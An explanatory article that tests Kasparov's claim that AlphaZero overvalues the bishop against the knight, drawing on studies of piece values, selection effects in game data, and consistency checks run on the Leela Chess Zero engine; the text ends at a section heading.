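# Knowledge gaps and inconsistent valuations in AI systems trained on large datasets: the bishop and the knight in chess, and what follows for language and decision systems

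## Kasparov's claim about AlphaZero, and the background it needs

AlphaZero is a program that plays chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. The company DeepMind introduced it in December 2017 in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017). Earlier chess programs judged positions by criteria that strong human players had helped to write. AlphaZero started with the rules and learned to judge positions by playing millions of games against itself. After four hours of training, it was stronger than Stockfish, a leading program of the older kind.

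A system that learns from examples can arrive at values that are about right for most cases but badly wrong for some. It can also assign different values to two cases that deserve the same one, and where cases are rare it may have almost no evidence for the value it assigns. Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion in 1985 and lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997, gave a concrete example of this worry when he said that AlphaZero had learned to overrate the bishop against the knight. Chess is convenient for examining the idea because games have definite results. Language models and systems that make decisions about people may have the same faults, but the right answer is often harder to establish for them.

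### The bishop and the knight

Each player starts with two bishops and two knights. A bishop moves any number of squares along a diagonal until another piece blocks it. All the squares on a diagonal are the same colour, so a bishop that starts on a light square can never reach or attack a dark one. A knight moves two squares along a row or column and then one square to the side, jumping over any pieces in between. Each move takes it to a square of the opposite colour, and over several moves it can reach any square on the board. On an empty board, a bishop attacks 13 squares from the centre and 7 from a corner, while a knight attacks 8 from the centre and 2 from a corner.

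Beginners learn a short list of piece values, which *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on chess.com, gives in its classical form: nine pawns for a queen, five for a rook, and three each for a bishop and a knight. Although the bishop and knight are listed as equal, their values can differ a good deal in practice, depending mostly on the pawns. In an open position, where exchanges have cleared the pawns from the centre, a bishop has long diagonals and can act on both sides of the board at once, while a knight needs several moves to cross. In a blocked position, the two sides' pawns stand head to head and cannot advance. A bishop whose own pawns stand on squares of its colour may then have only two or three squares to go to, while a knight can hop over the same pawns and settle on a square from which no enemy pawn can drive it away.

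A player who has both bishops, the "bishop pair", covers squares of both colours, so the pair is usually worth more than twice a single bishop. A bishop therefore has both a general piece value, which is one fixed number averaged over all positions, and a relative piece value, which is what it contributes in a particular position.

### What Kasparov said

In *Garry Kasparov*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kasparov said that he had looked at many of AlphaZero's games, had visited DeepMind's laboratory, and knew that there were "certain weaknesses". He said that if a powerful computer with a human helper exposed them, AlphaZero would need "hundreds of thousands" of games to correct them, even if it kept losing, whereas humans were more flexible. He did not say what the weaknesses were, and bishops did not come up.

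In Wired's *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), Kasparov explained how a person could help another chess engine against AlphaZero. He said AlphaZero had made some inaccurate evaluations, and gave the bishop as an example. Across 60 million games, he said, the bishop had been the dominant piece far more often, so he thought AlphaZero had "added too much advantage to bishop in terms of numbers". He suggested that the helper steer the game into positions where this inaccuracy would lead to mistakes.

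Kasparov named no position in which AlphaZero had misjudged a bishop and gave no measurement of the error. Both remarks are impressions that one of the strongest players in history formed by going through games. That makes them a good source of hypotheses, and his "I think" in the Wired interview suggests that he offered the point about the bishop as a hypothesis.

Kasparov had made nearly the same argument in 2018, but drew a different conclusion from it. In January of that year ChessBase (2018), a chess news site, summarised a video in which he answered questions from Twitter users. He put the bishop above the knight and agreed with the former world champion Bobby Fischer that it is worth about 3.25 pawns, because millions of engine games had shown the bishop to be the more useful piece in many more cases. He therefore used the bishop's success to justify a premium of a quarter of a pawn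 in 2018, and to explain why AlphaZero's premium was too big in 2020. But a bishop that really does better deserves a higher value. For the later claim to hold, either the games must have overstated what the bishop contributed, or AlphaZero must have applied a fair average to positions where it does not hold. Kasparov did not say which he meant.

Kasparov had earlier written more favorably about AlphaZero's piece values. In a December 2018 editorial for *Science*, he credited the program with re-evaluating the relative values of the pieces and wrote that its style "reflects the truth" because no programmer's prejudices had gone into it. Near the end, he warned that even in a closed system like chess, an AI will in some cases fail to detect exceptions to its rules.

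His more recent comments are more general. *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (Friedel, 2026) contains excerpts from a *Washington Post* interview in which Kasparov says that machines amplify both good and bad, and that the danger comes from human bad actors. He told Wired much the same in 2020. The excerpts do not mention AlphaZero or the value of the pieces.

### How AlphaZero arrives at a number

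An evaluation is the number a system assigns to a position to represent the expected result of the game from there. Chess engines usually report it in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. The version of Stockfish that AlphaZero played against calculated it as a weighted sum. Silver and colleagues write this as v = φ(s)ᵀw, where φ(s) is a list of features of the position s and w is a list of weights. The features include material, mobility, pawn structure, king safety and the bishop pair. A programmer can look up the value of a bishop in a program of this type and change it.

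AlphaZero has no stored value for the bishop. It evaluates positions with a neural network, a large mathematical function f with adjustable parameters θ. The network takes in the whole board position s and produces two outputs, written (p, v) = f_θ(s). The policy output p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, which steers the search towards promising moves. The value output v estimates the expected result, counting a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. If a player would win 40 per cent of games from some position, draw 50 per cent and lose 10 per cent, the right value is +0.3. When researchers quote piece values for AlphaZero, they have estimated them after training. Kasparov's "in terms of numbers" therefore cannot refer to a setting in the program. A charitable reading is that, over many positions, v is too high for the side with the bishop.

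The network learns by self-play. Starting from random parameters, the program plays both sides of a game, and the final result z becomes the label of the positions that occurred in it. The training procedure then adjusts θ so as to reduce

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term penalises the gap between the predicted and actual result. The second pulls the policy towards π, the move probabilities the program reached after looking ahead, and the third keeps the parameters small. The improved network then plays the next games. Because the first term is a squared error, a network that fails to distinguish two kinds of position minimises that error by giving both the average of their results. Its evaluation of a single position can therefore reflect an average over millions of games.

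Silver and colleagues made 700,000 such adjustments for chess, each on 4,096 positions. Training took nine hours and 44 million games, so the 60 million that Kasparov mentioned in both interviews is too high. In the journal version of the work, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), 60 million is the number of positions that Stockfish examines per second, compared with 60,000 for AlphaZero. Kasparov may have confused the two figures, but this is a guess. The error barely weakens his argument, since 44 million games are more than enough to show a statistical tendency.

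More importantly, AlphaZero produced all of the games itself, though Kasparov's wording suggests that it learned how bishops fare from an existing collection. Its earliest games were at the level of random play, and its later ones were above the level of Stockfish, which it overtook after about 300,000 of the 700,000 training steps. Any success the bishop had in these games therefore came when AlphaZero was playing against itself, at whatever strength it had reached by then.

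The training distribution is the mix of cases in the training data and how often each occurs. In self-play this mix shifts as the program improves, because the current network chooses the moves that lead to the next positions. Silver and colleagues add some random noise to the choice of moves so that the program also tries others. Even so, the adjustments used only about 2.9 billion positions, repeats included, while chess has some 10⁴⁷ possible ones according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games. For nearly all of them, the network has to generalise from similar positions in its training data.

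AlphaZero chooses each move by combining its network's output with a search, in which it looks ahead through possible moves and replies. In training it ran 800 simulations for each move. Each simulation follows a line of play down a branching tree, favouring moves with a high probability, a high value and few visits so far, and the program averages the evaluations it collects. Silver and colleagues argue that the network's errors tend to cancel in such an average. Stockfish's method, which assumes that each side plays its best move at every step, can instead carry the largest error to the top of the tree.

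That argument works for errors that scatter in both directions. But if the search overrates a bishop that stays on the board in every line it examines, every evaluation errs in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the error. Search can correct it only where the lines run far enough for the bishop to be captured, or for its uselessness to show in the result.

### Five claims in one

Kasparov's remarks run together several propositions that could be true or false separately.

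1. **The average is too high.** Over some stated set of positions, AlphaZero gives the bishop more, relative to the knight, than results justify.
2. **The value ignores context.** AlphaZero credits the bishop with much the same advantage in positions where it has little to do.
3. **An opponent can exploit the error.** A player who knows of it can reach positions where AlphaZero goes wrong, and can gain enough there to affect the result.
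4. **Correction is slow.** Once the weakness is in the open, AlphaZero needs hundreds of thousands of further games to lose it.
5. **Other learning systems share the fault.** What happened with the bishop happens wherever a system takes its values from a large body of examples.

Kasparov stated the first, third and fourth more or less outright. The second is an interpretation, though his advice to look for particular positions makes little sense without something like it. The fifth goes furthest beyond what he said. The closest he comes to it is the sentence about missed exceptions in his *Science* editorial, and that sentence does not mention piece values.

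DeepMind's published matches bear on two of these claims but settle neither. In several games AlphaZero gave up pieces for a long-term advantage, and Silver and colleagues take this to suggest a more "context-dependent" evaluation than that of rule-based programs. These sacrifices are evidence against a crude reading of the second claim, because a program that merely added up fixed piece values would rarely make them. But the interpretation is the developers' own, based on selected games, and it does not isolate how AlphaZero values bishops. A network could be sensitive to context in general and still overvalue bishops behind blocked pawns.

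AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6 in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish. It also won matches that began from common human openings or from the openings of a computer championship. If it had a serious weakness with bishops, Stockfish seldom exploited it. But Stockfish was playing normally, and nobody had chosen the starting positions to set bishops against knights. Kasparov was proposing a deliberate search for positions that AlphaZero handles badly, which is a harder test than any of these matches.

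In the fourth claim, "slow" can only refer to the number of examples. DeepMind's training run played about 80,000 games a minute, so hundreds of thousands of games would take only minutes.

### Four faults that look alike

Someone who says a program overrates the bishop could mean any of several defects, and a test that detects one may miss the others. The figures in the examples below are invented.

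If the results over a large set of positions support valuing a bishop at 3.3 pawns, but the program's evaluations imply 3.6, the program has a *wrong average*. Anyone making this criticism has to specify the set of positions, because a bishop may well be worth more in AlphaZero's own games than in games between human amateurs, and each figure could be correct for its own set.

A *context-blind value* is one that stays the same when the circumstances should change it. Here the program values the bishop at 3.3 pawns both when it commands two open diagonals and when it is stuck behind its own pawns. Even if 3.3 is exactly right on average, the program underrates the bishop in the open position and overrates it in the blocked one, and an opponent could profit by aiming for the blocked one. Of the four faults, this one best fits Kasparov's advice.

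*Inconsistent valuation* means that two or more judgments by one system cannot all be right. Take a position in which neither side may castle any longer, and reflect it from left to right, so that a bishop on the third column from the left moves to the third from the right. The same rules apply to both positions, so the expected result must be the same. If the network gives +0.20 for one and +0.05 for the other, at least one number is wrong, and a tester can establish that without knowing which. AlphaZero has no built-in protection against this. Silver and colleagues neither added reflected positions to its training data nor reflected the board during search, because castling differs between the two sides of the board and the rules of chess are therefore not symmetrical in general. A consistency check is a test that compares a system's answers to related questions in this way, without needing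 the right answers.

A *knowledge gap* is a kind of case that a system gets wrong because its training data rarely or never included it. A player's two bishops normally stand on squares of different colours. Both can stand on dark squares only if a pawn has reached the far end of the board and the player has turned it into a bishop, where nearly everyone would choose a queen. A king and two ordinary bishops can force checkmate against a bare king, but with two dark-squared bishops checkmate is impossible because neither can attack a light square. A network trained on many ordinary bishop pairs and almost none of this kind might well output a value near +1 for a certain draw. Such positions are so rare that the error would hardly change the average value of a bishop. A tester who sampled positions from normal games would probably never find the error, and would need to set up the position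 deliberately.

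## How a piece gets its value from game results

AlphaZero stores no value for the bishop, so researchers have to estimate one from outside. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) fitted a simple statistical model to the results of the program's games. Their estimates put the bishop a little over a quarter of a pawn above the knight, which fits Kasparov's impression that AlphaZero favours bishops. It is harder to tell whether AlphaZero favours them too much, because these estimates also depend on what the statistical model leaves out and on which positions the players chose to enter.

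### Fitting piece values to results

Tomašev and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, trained AlphaZero separately for ordinary chess and for each of nine variants to find out how chess would play under different rules. One variant removes castling, and another lets pawns also move sideways. Players new to a variant need rough piece values to judge which exchanges to accept, so the researchers estimated values for each version.

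For ordinary chess, the researchers used 10,000 games that AlphaZero played against itself at one second per move. A program that always plays its best move tends to repeat the same game, so they had AlphaZero choose the first ten moves on each side partly at random, favoring moves that its search had examined more often.

They then reduced each position to five differences: how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens the player to move had than the opponent. If that player has two bishops and a knight against a bishop and two knights, with all else equal, the difference is +1 for bishops, −1 for knights and 0 for the rest. This leaves out where the pieces stand.

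The model predicts the result of the game from these differences alone:

g(s) = tanh(w₀ + w_P d_P + w_N d_N + w_B d_B + w_R d_R + w_Q d_Q).

Each d is one of the five differences in position s, and each w is a weight that the researchers estimated. The constant w₀ accounts for any advantage the player to move has when material is equal. The function tanh keeps the prediction between −1 and +1, the scale of the results. It also makes each extra piece count for less when a player is already far ahead. Suppose, for illustration, that a pawn has a weight of 0.1, the other pieces are in the proportions given below, and w₀ is zero. The prediction is 0.51 for a player who is a rook ahead, 0.74 for a player who is a queen ahead, and 0.91 for a player who is ahead by both, so the rook adds only 0.17 on top of the queen.

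Tomašev and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the average of (z − g(s))², where z is the result of the game, as in AlphaZero's own training. They then divided every weight by the pawn's weight, so that a pawn is worth 1. For ordinary chess, this gave 3.05 for a knight, 3.33 for a bishop, 5.63 for a rook and 9.5 for a queen.

A gap of 0.28 between bishop and knight has only a small effect on results. With the invented pawn weight of 0.1, having a bishop where the opponent has a knight raises the expected result from 0 to 0.028. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half, that is about 51.4 points from 100 games instead of 50.

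Because piece values are divided by the pawn's weight, a change to the pawn affects all the others. In a variant where pawns can move sideways, the knight drops to 1.80 and the bishop to 1.98, although both pieces move exactly as before. The pawns have become stronger, so the other pieces are worth less relative to them. A general piece value therefore describes the whole game and its players, not the piece alone.

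The bishop was valued above the knight in all ten versions of chess. Each version had its own training run and its own 10,000 games, so the direction of the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in one sample. The size of the difference varies from 0.12 in a variant where players may capture their own pieces to 0.28 in ordinary chess. Tomašev and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is unclear how much of this variation is due to chance.

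The researchers also warn readers not to take the values as a "gold standard". AlphaZero's games do not cover the full variety of human play, and they last longer than human games. AlphaZero's training rewarded a slow win as much as a quick one, so it often wins slowly. Long games contribute more positions, many from late stages when few pawns are left and a bishop usually has open diagonals. If the researchers drew positions evenly from all the games, these late positions would push the bishop's value up.

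### The bishop pair inside the average

In 1999 the grandmaster Larry Kaufman gave the bishop and the knight the same value, 3.25 pawns, and added a separate bonus for the bishop pair. This may be consistent with the AlphaZero estimate, which values the bishop above the knight, because a model that only counts pieces can account for the bonus only by raising the value of each bishop.

A made-up case shows how this works. Suppose that a lone bishop is worth exactly as much as a knight and that having both bishops is worth an extra 0.5 pawns. Now take positions in which one player has a bishop where the other has a knight. Sometimes this is a single bishop against a single knight, and the true advantage is zero. Sometimes it is two bishops against a bishop and a knight, and the true advantage is 0.5. The piece counts differ by +1 and −1 in both cases, so the model has to give both the same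 prediction. (With two bishops against two knights the differences would be +2 and −2, and the example leaves those positions out.)

Minimising squared error makes that shared prediction the average of the two. If q is the share of cases in which the player with the extra bishop has the pair, then

estimated gap = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0 = 0.5q.

A gap of 0.28 would need q = 0.56. If the pair were present in 56 per cent of these cases, the model would give a bishop a value 0.28 higher than a knight's, even though a lone bishop is worth no more than a knight. The pair could therefore explain the whole result with quite ordinary numbers, but the calculation does not prove that it does, because Tomašev and colleagues do not report this share and the half-pawn bonus is an assumption.

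The value of 0.28 in this example is correct as an average, but it is 0.28 too high for the lone bishop and 0.22 too low for the pair. It also changes with the mix of games. If players kept the pair in 80 per cent of the cases, the same method would give a gap of 0.40, and at 20 per cent it would give 0.10. Two collections of games can therefore give quite different values for the bishop even when any given position is worth the same in both.

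Adding a feature that records whether each player has both bishops would fix this particular problem. The model could then give the bishop the same value as the knight and assign the half pawn to the pair. But someone has to know that the pair matters before adding the feature, and the bishop's value also depends on many other things.

Kaufman later raised his value for the bishop. *PAWN* (Tang, Davulcu and colleagues, 2026) gives his 2022 values for the middlegame with queens still on the board as 3.25 for a knight and 3.5 for a bishop, with the bishop pair counted separately. If those values are right, a bishop is worth more than a knight even without the pair bonus, so the pair alone is less likely to account for the 0.28.

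### Two bishops on the same square

Tang and colleagues set out to measure how much the rest of the board matters. They define the relative value of a piece x in a position P as

v_x = E(P) − E(P without x),

where E is an engine's evaluation in centipawns. If an engine gives White +40 in some position and −460 once White's bishop is gone, the bishop was worth 500 there. (These figures are invented.) Engines report an advantage for White as a positive number and one for Black as a negative number, so a useful black piece gets a negative value under this definition. The figures for black pieces below leave out the sign.

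Their main dataset came from 7,656 games that grandmasters played at slow time limits in 2023. The researchers took about 534,000 different positions, removed each piece except the kings in turn, and had the engine Stockfish 17 evaluate the board with and without it. This produced some 12 million piece values. They could not compute about 1 per cent of the values, partly because removing a piece sometimes leaves an illegal position.

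Tang and colleagues then trained neural networks to predict the values without running the engine. The simpler networks received only the piece's type, colour and square. The fuller ones also received a 512-number summary of the whole board, produced by a separate network trained to compress a position so that a second network could rebuild it.

The clearest example has a black bishop on g7 in two different games. In one, White's pawns on d4, e5 and f4 block the bishop's long diagonal. In the other, the diagonal is open and the bishop takes part in an attack on c3. The network with the board summary gave the blocked bishop 453 centipawns and the active one 950. The network without it gave both 539 because its input was identical. These values are all predictions, so the example shows how information about the board changes them, not how close either network came to Stockfish's own values.

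Knights also vary in value. In another game, the fuller network gave 703 centipawns to a white knight on d6 that supported an attack on the black king, and 355 to a black knight far from where it was needed. In an opening position analysed in detail, a bishop on c6 had a higher value than three of the rooks, because it prevented a particular knight manoeuvre and the rooks were not yet active. The general gap between a bishop and a knight is minor compared with these differences.

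The improvement across the whole dataset was smaller than the example suggests. On games held back from training, the best of the simpler networks missed Stockfish's value by 78 centipawns on average, and the best of the fuller ones by 65, a reduction of 16 per cent. On a second dataset, from games by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen at all speeds, the error fell from 83 to 73. Making the simpler network larger barely changed its error, which differed by less than 1 centipawn across the three sizes the researchers tried. The simpler networks were therefore limited by missing information about the board rather than by their size.

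An average error of 65 centipawns leaves much unexplained, but this may be partly due to the networks themselves. The board summary did not include whose turn it was or whether castling was still allowed, both of which AlphaZero's network receives along with the pieces. A piece under attack can be worth very different amounts depending on who moves next. The fuller network also had a noticeably lower error, 53, on the games it had trained on, so it had partly memorised them. The figure of 65 is therefore the error of one fairly simple predictor, and a network might be able to value a piece in context more accurately.

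Tang and colleagues also used their data to derive general piece values from relative ones. They divided the median value of each type of piece by the median for a pawn, which gave 3.29 for a knight and 3.54 for a bishop. The gap of 0.25 is very close to the one from AlphaZero's games, even though the engine, games and method were all different.

The same procedure gave a rook only 3.77 and a queen only 5.14, far below any accepted value. The researchers suspect this is because recent versions of Stockfish tie their evaluations to the chances of winning, drawing and losing. Once a player is losing anyway, it matters less whether the missing piece is a rook or a queen. Since a bishop and a knight are worth about the same, this effect should change their values about equally, so the comparison between them is more reliable than the values for the rook and queen.

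The bishop pair also affects this estimate, but in a different way. Under the earlier assumptions of 3.25 pawns for a single bishop and an extra 0.5 for the pair, two bishops together are worth 7 pawns. Removing either one leaves 3.25, so each has a value of 3.75 under the definition. The two values add up to 7.5 because each includes the whole bonus. Tang and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that removing one piece can change what the others are worth.

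Their published counts allow a rough estimate of how often this happened. The main dataset has values for about 747,000 white bishops in 534,000 positions, or 1.4 per position. Since a player almost never has more than two, White must have had both in at least 40 per cent of the positions, and at least 57 per cent of the white bishops in the data belonged to a pair. A bonus of half a pawn for the pair would raise the average bishop's value by about 0.29 pawns, enough to account for the whole gap of 0.25. Stockfish's evaluations are therefore equally compatible with a lone bishop worth no more than a knight and with a smaller pair bonus plus a small advantage for every bishop.

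### Positions that players choose

A value estimated from game results can be misleading if it leaves out context. It can also be misleading because players choose which pieces to keep, and they base that choice on the same things that make a piece good or bad. An experiment would instead assign bishops and knights at random.

Strong players rarely give up a queen for less than its value unless they see that doing so will win the game. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 positions in which a player has just given up a queen for very little. In 900 of them the player did it deliberately and won 85 per cent of the time. In the other 100 it was a blunder and the player lost. The player without the queen therefore won 765 of the 1,000 games. A program that learned only from these positions, and recorded only that the queen was gone, would give losing the queen a positive value.

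Giving up a queen can be a sign that a player is winning. When a grandmaster does it deliberately, a spectator who cannot follow the position would do well to bet on the grandmaster. But this pattern is misleading as advice, because the recorded games were won by the attack that came with the sacrifice, and a player who gives up a queen for no reason does not gain such an attack.

More games would not help. In a 2017 column for *Fortune*, Kasparov wrote that people had tried in the 1980s to make chess machines learn from examples, but had too little data and could not sift it fast enough. He thought that examples worthless by the thousand can become powerful by the billion. A larger sample does reduce errors due to chance, but a billion games with the same habits of sacrifice would produce the same 76.5 per cent.

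Nothing so extreme happened in the estimates from AlphaZero's games, which kept the queen at 9.5. AlphaZero also had some protection during training, because its near-random early games must have included many pointless queen losses, and the noise in its choice of moves will have added a few more later. But the protection from the early games does not last. In a later training run with much the same settings, the network learned only from the latest million positions, so newer games replaced older ones. Once the early games were gone, only random choices and the program's own mistakes could supply new examples of unsound sacrifices.

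With bishops the same effect is less dramatic and harder to notice. Suppose that open and blocked positions arise equally often, and that a bishop is worth 0.5 pawns more than a knight in the open ones and 0.3 less in the blocked ones. Over all positions the bishop's advantage is 0.10. Good players see a blocked position coming, though, and try to exchange the bishop before it gets stuck. If they succeed two times out of three, only one blocked position with a bishop remains for every three open ones, and the average becomes

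(3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.30.

The measured advantage has tripled, although the bishop's value in each position on the board has not changed. Someone who took 0.30 as the value of a bishop in any position would give up too much for it.

This is probably the best argument for what Kasparov told *Wired*. If the bishop was the dominant piece in most of AlphaZero's games partly because AlphaZero got rid of its bad bishops in time, then the bishop's record overstates its value. But the argument applies only to a system that relies on the average. A network that distinguishes open from blocked positions can learn +0.5 for open positions and −0.3 for blocked ones from the same games. The players' choices make blocked positions with a bishop rarer in the data, but they do not change how those positions turn out.

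More exactly, the network's target is the expected result given the whole position, written E[z | s], where z is the result and s is the position. However the players reached a position, the result depends on how they play from there. In the queen sacrifice example, the winning attack is also visible on the board, so a network that takes it into account need not attribute the win to the missing queen. Selection distorts the learned values when a model cannot use the features that guided the players' choice, or when that choice makes some kinds of position so rare that the network must estimate their values from other kinds.

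### Does AlphaZero's network overrate the bishop?

The main objection to Kasparov is that the figure of 3.33 summarises the results of AlphaZero's games, not the program's own assessment of a bishop. The values of 3.05 and 3.33 come from applying a model that counts pieces to those results. AlphaZero does not use that model. Its network takes in the position of every piece, so it could give a blocked bishop almost no value and still produce games from which the counting model extracts 3.33.

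The size of the number does not look suspicious either. The table compares the estimates with some values people had proposed, most of them long before AlphaZero existed.

| Source of the values | Knight | Bishop | Gap | Separate bonus for the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional list | 3 | 3 | 0 | no |
| Alan Turing, 1953 | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | no |
| Bobby Fischer | 3 | 3.25 | 0.25 | no |
| Larry Kaufman, 1999 | 3.25 | 3.25 | 0 | yes |
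| Larry Kaufman, 2022 | 3.25 | 3.5 | 0.25 | yes |
| AlphaZero's games (Tomašev and colleagues) | 3.05 | 3.33 | 0.28 | no |
| Stockfish 17 (Tang and colleagues) | 3.29 | 3.54 | 0.25 | no |

The gap between the bishop's and knight's values from AlphaZero's games is 0.03 pawns larger than Fischer's, and Kasparov endorsed Fischer's value for the bishop in 2018. Turing's gap is almost twice AlphaZero's. If AlphaZero "added too much", either the excess does not appear in the average, or Fischer and Kasparov added nearly as much.

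A better measurement uses the network's evaluation v instead of game results, and researchers have made it at many points during a training run of a million steps. They took 100,000 positions from human games and kept those in which the two sides had different numbers of at least one type of piece. At each point in training, they fitted the same kind of model as before, a weighted sum of piece differences inside a tanh, to the network's v. They minimised absolute errors because minimising squared errors had made the piece weights too low.

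Most of the learning about material took place between 10,000 and 30,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility began to influence the evaluation at about 32,000 steps. After 128,000 steps, about an eighth of the way through training, the weights had come close to the values in common use.

Kramnik came to a similar view before seeing these measurements, after looking through sample games between versions of the program from different stages of training. The 16,000-step version misjudged material in complicated positions and lost pieces through bad exchanges, while the 32,000-step version judged material well. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, he mainly noticed better judgment of which attacks would work. So the general values were in place early, while the program still had a lot to learn. In DeepMind's original training run, AlphaZero needed more than twice 128,000 steps to overtake Stockfish.

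These measurements are evidence against a large error, because the weights would not have settled near the usual values if the network had valued bishops at four or five pawns on average. An excess of one or two tenths of a pawn could easily have escaped notice. Because the model again only counted pieces, it also does not measure whether the network adjusts the bishop's value to the position. On an even mix of open and blocked positions, a network that gives the bishop +0.5 in open ones and −0.3 in blocked ones would get the same weight as a network that gives it +0.1 everywhere. Kasparov's advice to steer AlphaZero into particular positions would make sense only against the second network, which does not adjust the bishop's value.

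In the same research, the researchers tested whether a simple linear model could recover various chess concepts from the network's internal activity. It could recover many of them, including threats of checkmate and, to a large extent, Stockfish's overall score. It did poorly on the number of pawns on squares of the bishop's colour, which is the textbook sign of a bad bishop. This could mean that AlphaZero makes little use of this count. But the linear model did poorly on pawn concepts in general, and the method may be to blame. The model could draw on only a small part of the network, and information about up to eight pawns may be spread too widely for that. The network could also evaluate a bishop by the squares it can reach, without counting pawns.

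A direct test would compare the network's evaluations with game results in positions where one side has a bishop and the other a knight. If v and z are both measured from the perspective of the player with the bishop, an average z − v clearly below zero would mean that the network overrates the bishop. Testing open and blocked positions separately would show whether the value is merely too high or fails to respond to context, and separating out positions with the bishop pair would prevent the confusion described above. Neither Tomašev and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues ran such a test. The comparison of bishop and knight in Stockfish 17 comes closest, but it treats the engine's evaluations as correct and so cannot reveal an error in them.

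Such a test would need results from outside AlphaZero's ordinary games against itself. Training pushes v towards the average of z in those games, so for any large group of positions that the network can tell apart from others, the average of z − v will be near zero whether or not the network values the bishop correctly. If AlphaZero played knights poorly, for instance, the side with the bishop would win too often in its games, and its evaluations would closely match those results. The error would show up only against an opponent that played knights well.

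## When an engine values the same position in two ways

Nobody knows the true value of most chess positions, so it is hard to show that an engine has misjudged one. Consistency checks instead look for evaluations that cannot all be right. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, ran four such checks on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learns by self-play and searches much as AlphaZero does. Depending on the check, up to a fifth of the positions produced a small contradiction, and fewer than one in a thousand produced a large one. An engine of AlphaZero's type can therefore give two values to effectively the same position, but this does not by itself show that it overrates bishops.

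### How a contradiction proves an error

The method uses two relations, P between inputs and Q between answers. The tester chooses them so that whenever P holds between some inputs, Q must hold between their true answers. For a pair of reflected positions, P could be "these are mirror images, and neither side can castle", and Q would be "these values are equal". A system f is consistent if, for all inputs,

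P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

If P holds and the system's answers break Q, at least one of them is wrong, because the true answers would satisfy Q. The tester only needs to verify P and Q. Software engineers call this technique metamorphic testing and use it on programs whose correct output is unknown or takes a lot of work to determine.

The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum for the error. Let y be the unknown true value of two equivalent positions, and let a and b be the engine's evaluations of them. Then

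|a − y| + |b − y| ≥ |a − b|,

so at least one evaluation is wrong by half the difference or more. If an engine gives +0.6 and −0.2, one of the two is off by at least 0.4, whatever y is.

A single failed check shows that an engine is inconsistent, but no practical number of passed checks can show that it is consistent everywhere. Passing also does not show that the engine's valuations are correct. An engine that gave every position the value 0 would pass all four chess checks. An engine that overvalued every bishop by half a pawn would pass any check that only reflects the board, because the reflected position has the same number of bishops.

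### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Leela evaluates positions on AlphaZero's scale of −1 to +1. Fluri and colleagues let it search 400 nodes for each evaluation, where a node is one position in the tree of possible continuations. They chose settings that make the engine give practically the same value each time it evaluates the same position, so that chance could not produce the differences.

One check uses *board transformations*. Only pawn moves and castling depend on the board's direction. Without them, rotating the board by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, or reflecting it across either middle line or either diagonal, does not change the expected result. Such positions are rare in master games, so the researchers created 200,000 by placing the same four pieces for each side on random squares. They compared Leela's evaluations of the transformed boards and recorded the largest difference.

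The other three checks use 400,000 middlegame positions from master games. *Position mirroring* swaps White's and Black's arrangements and switches whose turn it is to move. The *forced moves* check uses positions with only one legal move, for instance when a king in check has only one square to go to. Since the player has no choice, the evaluation should be the same before and after the move. The *recommended moves* check plays the move Leela rates best. Leela's evaluation already assumes best play, so it should hardly change. Some drift is legitimate because uncertainty shrinks towards the end of the game, but Fluri and colleagues put it at only about 1/N, where N is the number of single moves still to come.

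The table gives the share of positions in which the evaluations differed by more than each amount.

| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.1 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

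A difference of 0.05 amounts to 2.5 points in 100 games. Under the illustrative pawn weight used earlier, having a bishop instead of a knight changed the expected result by 0.028. In a fifth of the pawnless positions, turning or reflecting the board therefore changed Leela's evaluation by more than the general difference between the two pieces. These errors may well go in both directions and cancel over many positions, so Leela's average value for the bishop could still be correct.

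Differences above 0.5 occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 transformed positions and about 120 of the 400,000 positions with a recommended move. In each of these, at least one evaluation was wrong by 0.25 or more, which is equivalent to 12.5 points in 100 games. The rates for the different checks are not directly comparable, because the board-transformation check compares several versions of each position and keeps the largest difference. This gives it more chances to find a contradiction than a check with only two versions.

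In one example from Fluri and colleagues, taken from a master-level game, it is Black's turn. Leela recommends moving a rook to e8 and gives Black a 68 per cent chance of winning. Leela defines the value of a position as the value of its best move, so 68 per cent is also its estimate for the rook move. Once the rook has moved and it is White's turn, Leela gives Black a 0 per cent chance of winning, because the move allows White to checkmate.

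The two evaluations are only one move apart, and Leela had already searched that move. The evaluation probably changes because the line gets more search once the move is played. Before the move, Leela divides its 400 nodes among Black's possible moves and White's replies to them. Afterwards, all 400 nodes go to White's replies to this one move, so the search can go deeper and find the mate.

Leela calculates the winning probability as ½(q + 1 − d), where q is its evaluation and d is its estimate of the probability of a draw. A winning probability of 68 per cent means that q was between 0.36 and 0.68, depending on d. If Leela then gave the mate a probability of 100 per cent, q fell to −1, a change of at least 1.36 on a scale from −1 to 1. This example also shows which evaluation was wrong, which a consistency check usually cannot do. In two other pictured examples, turning the board or swapping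 the colours changed the winning probability by up to 69 percentage points.

### Where the contradictions come from

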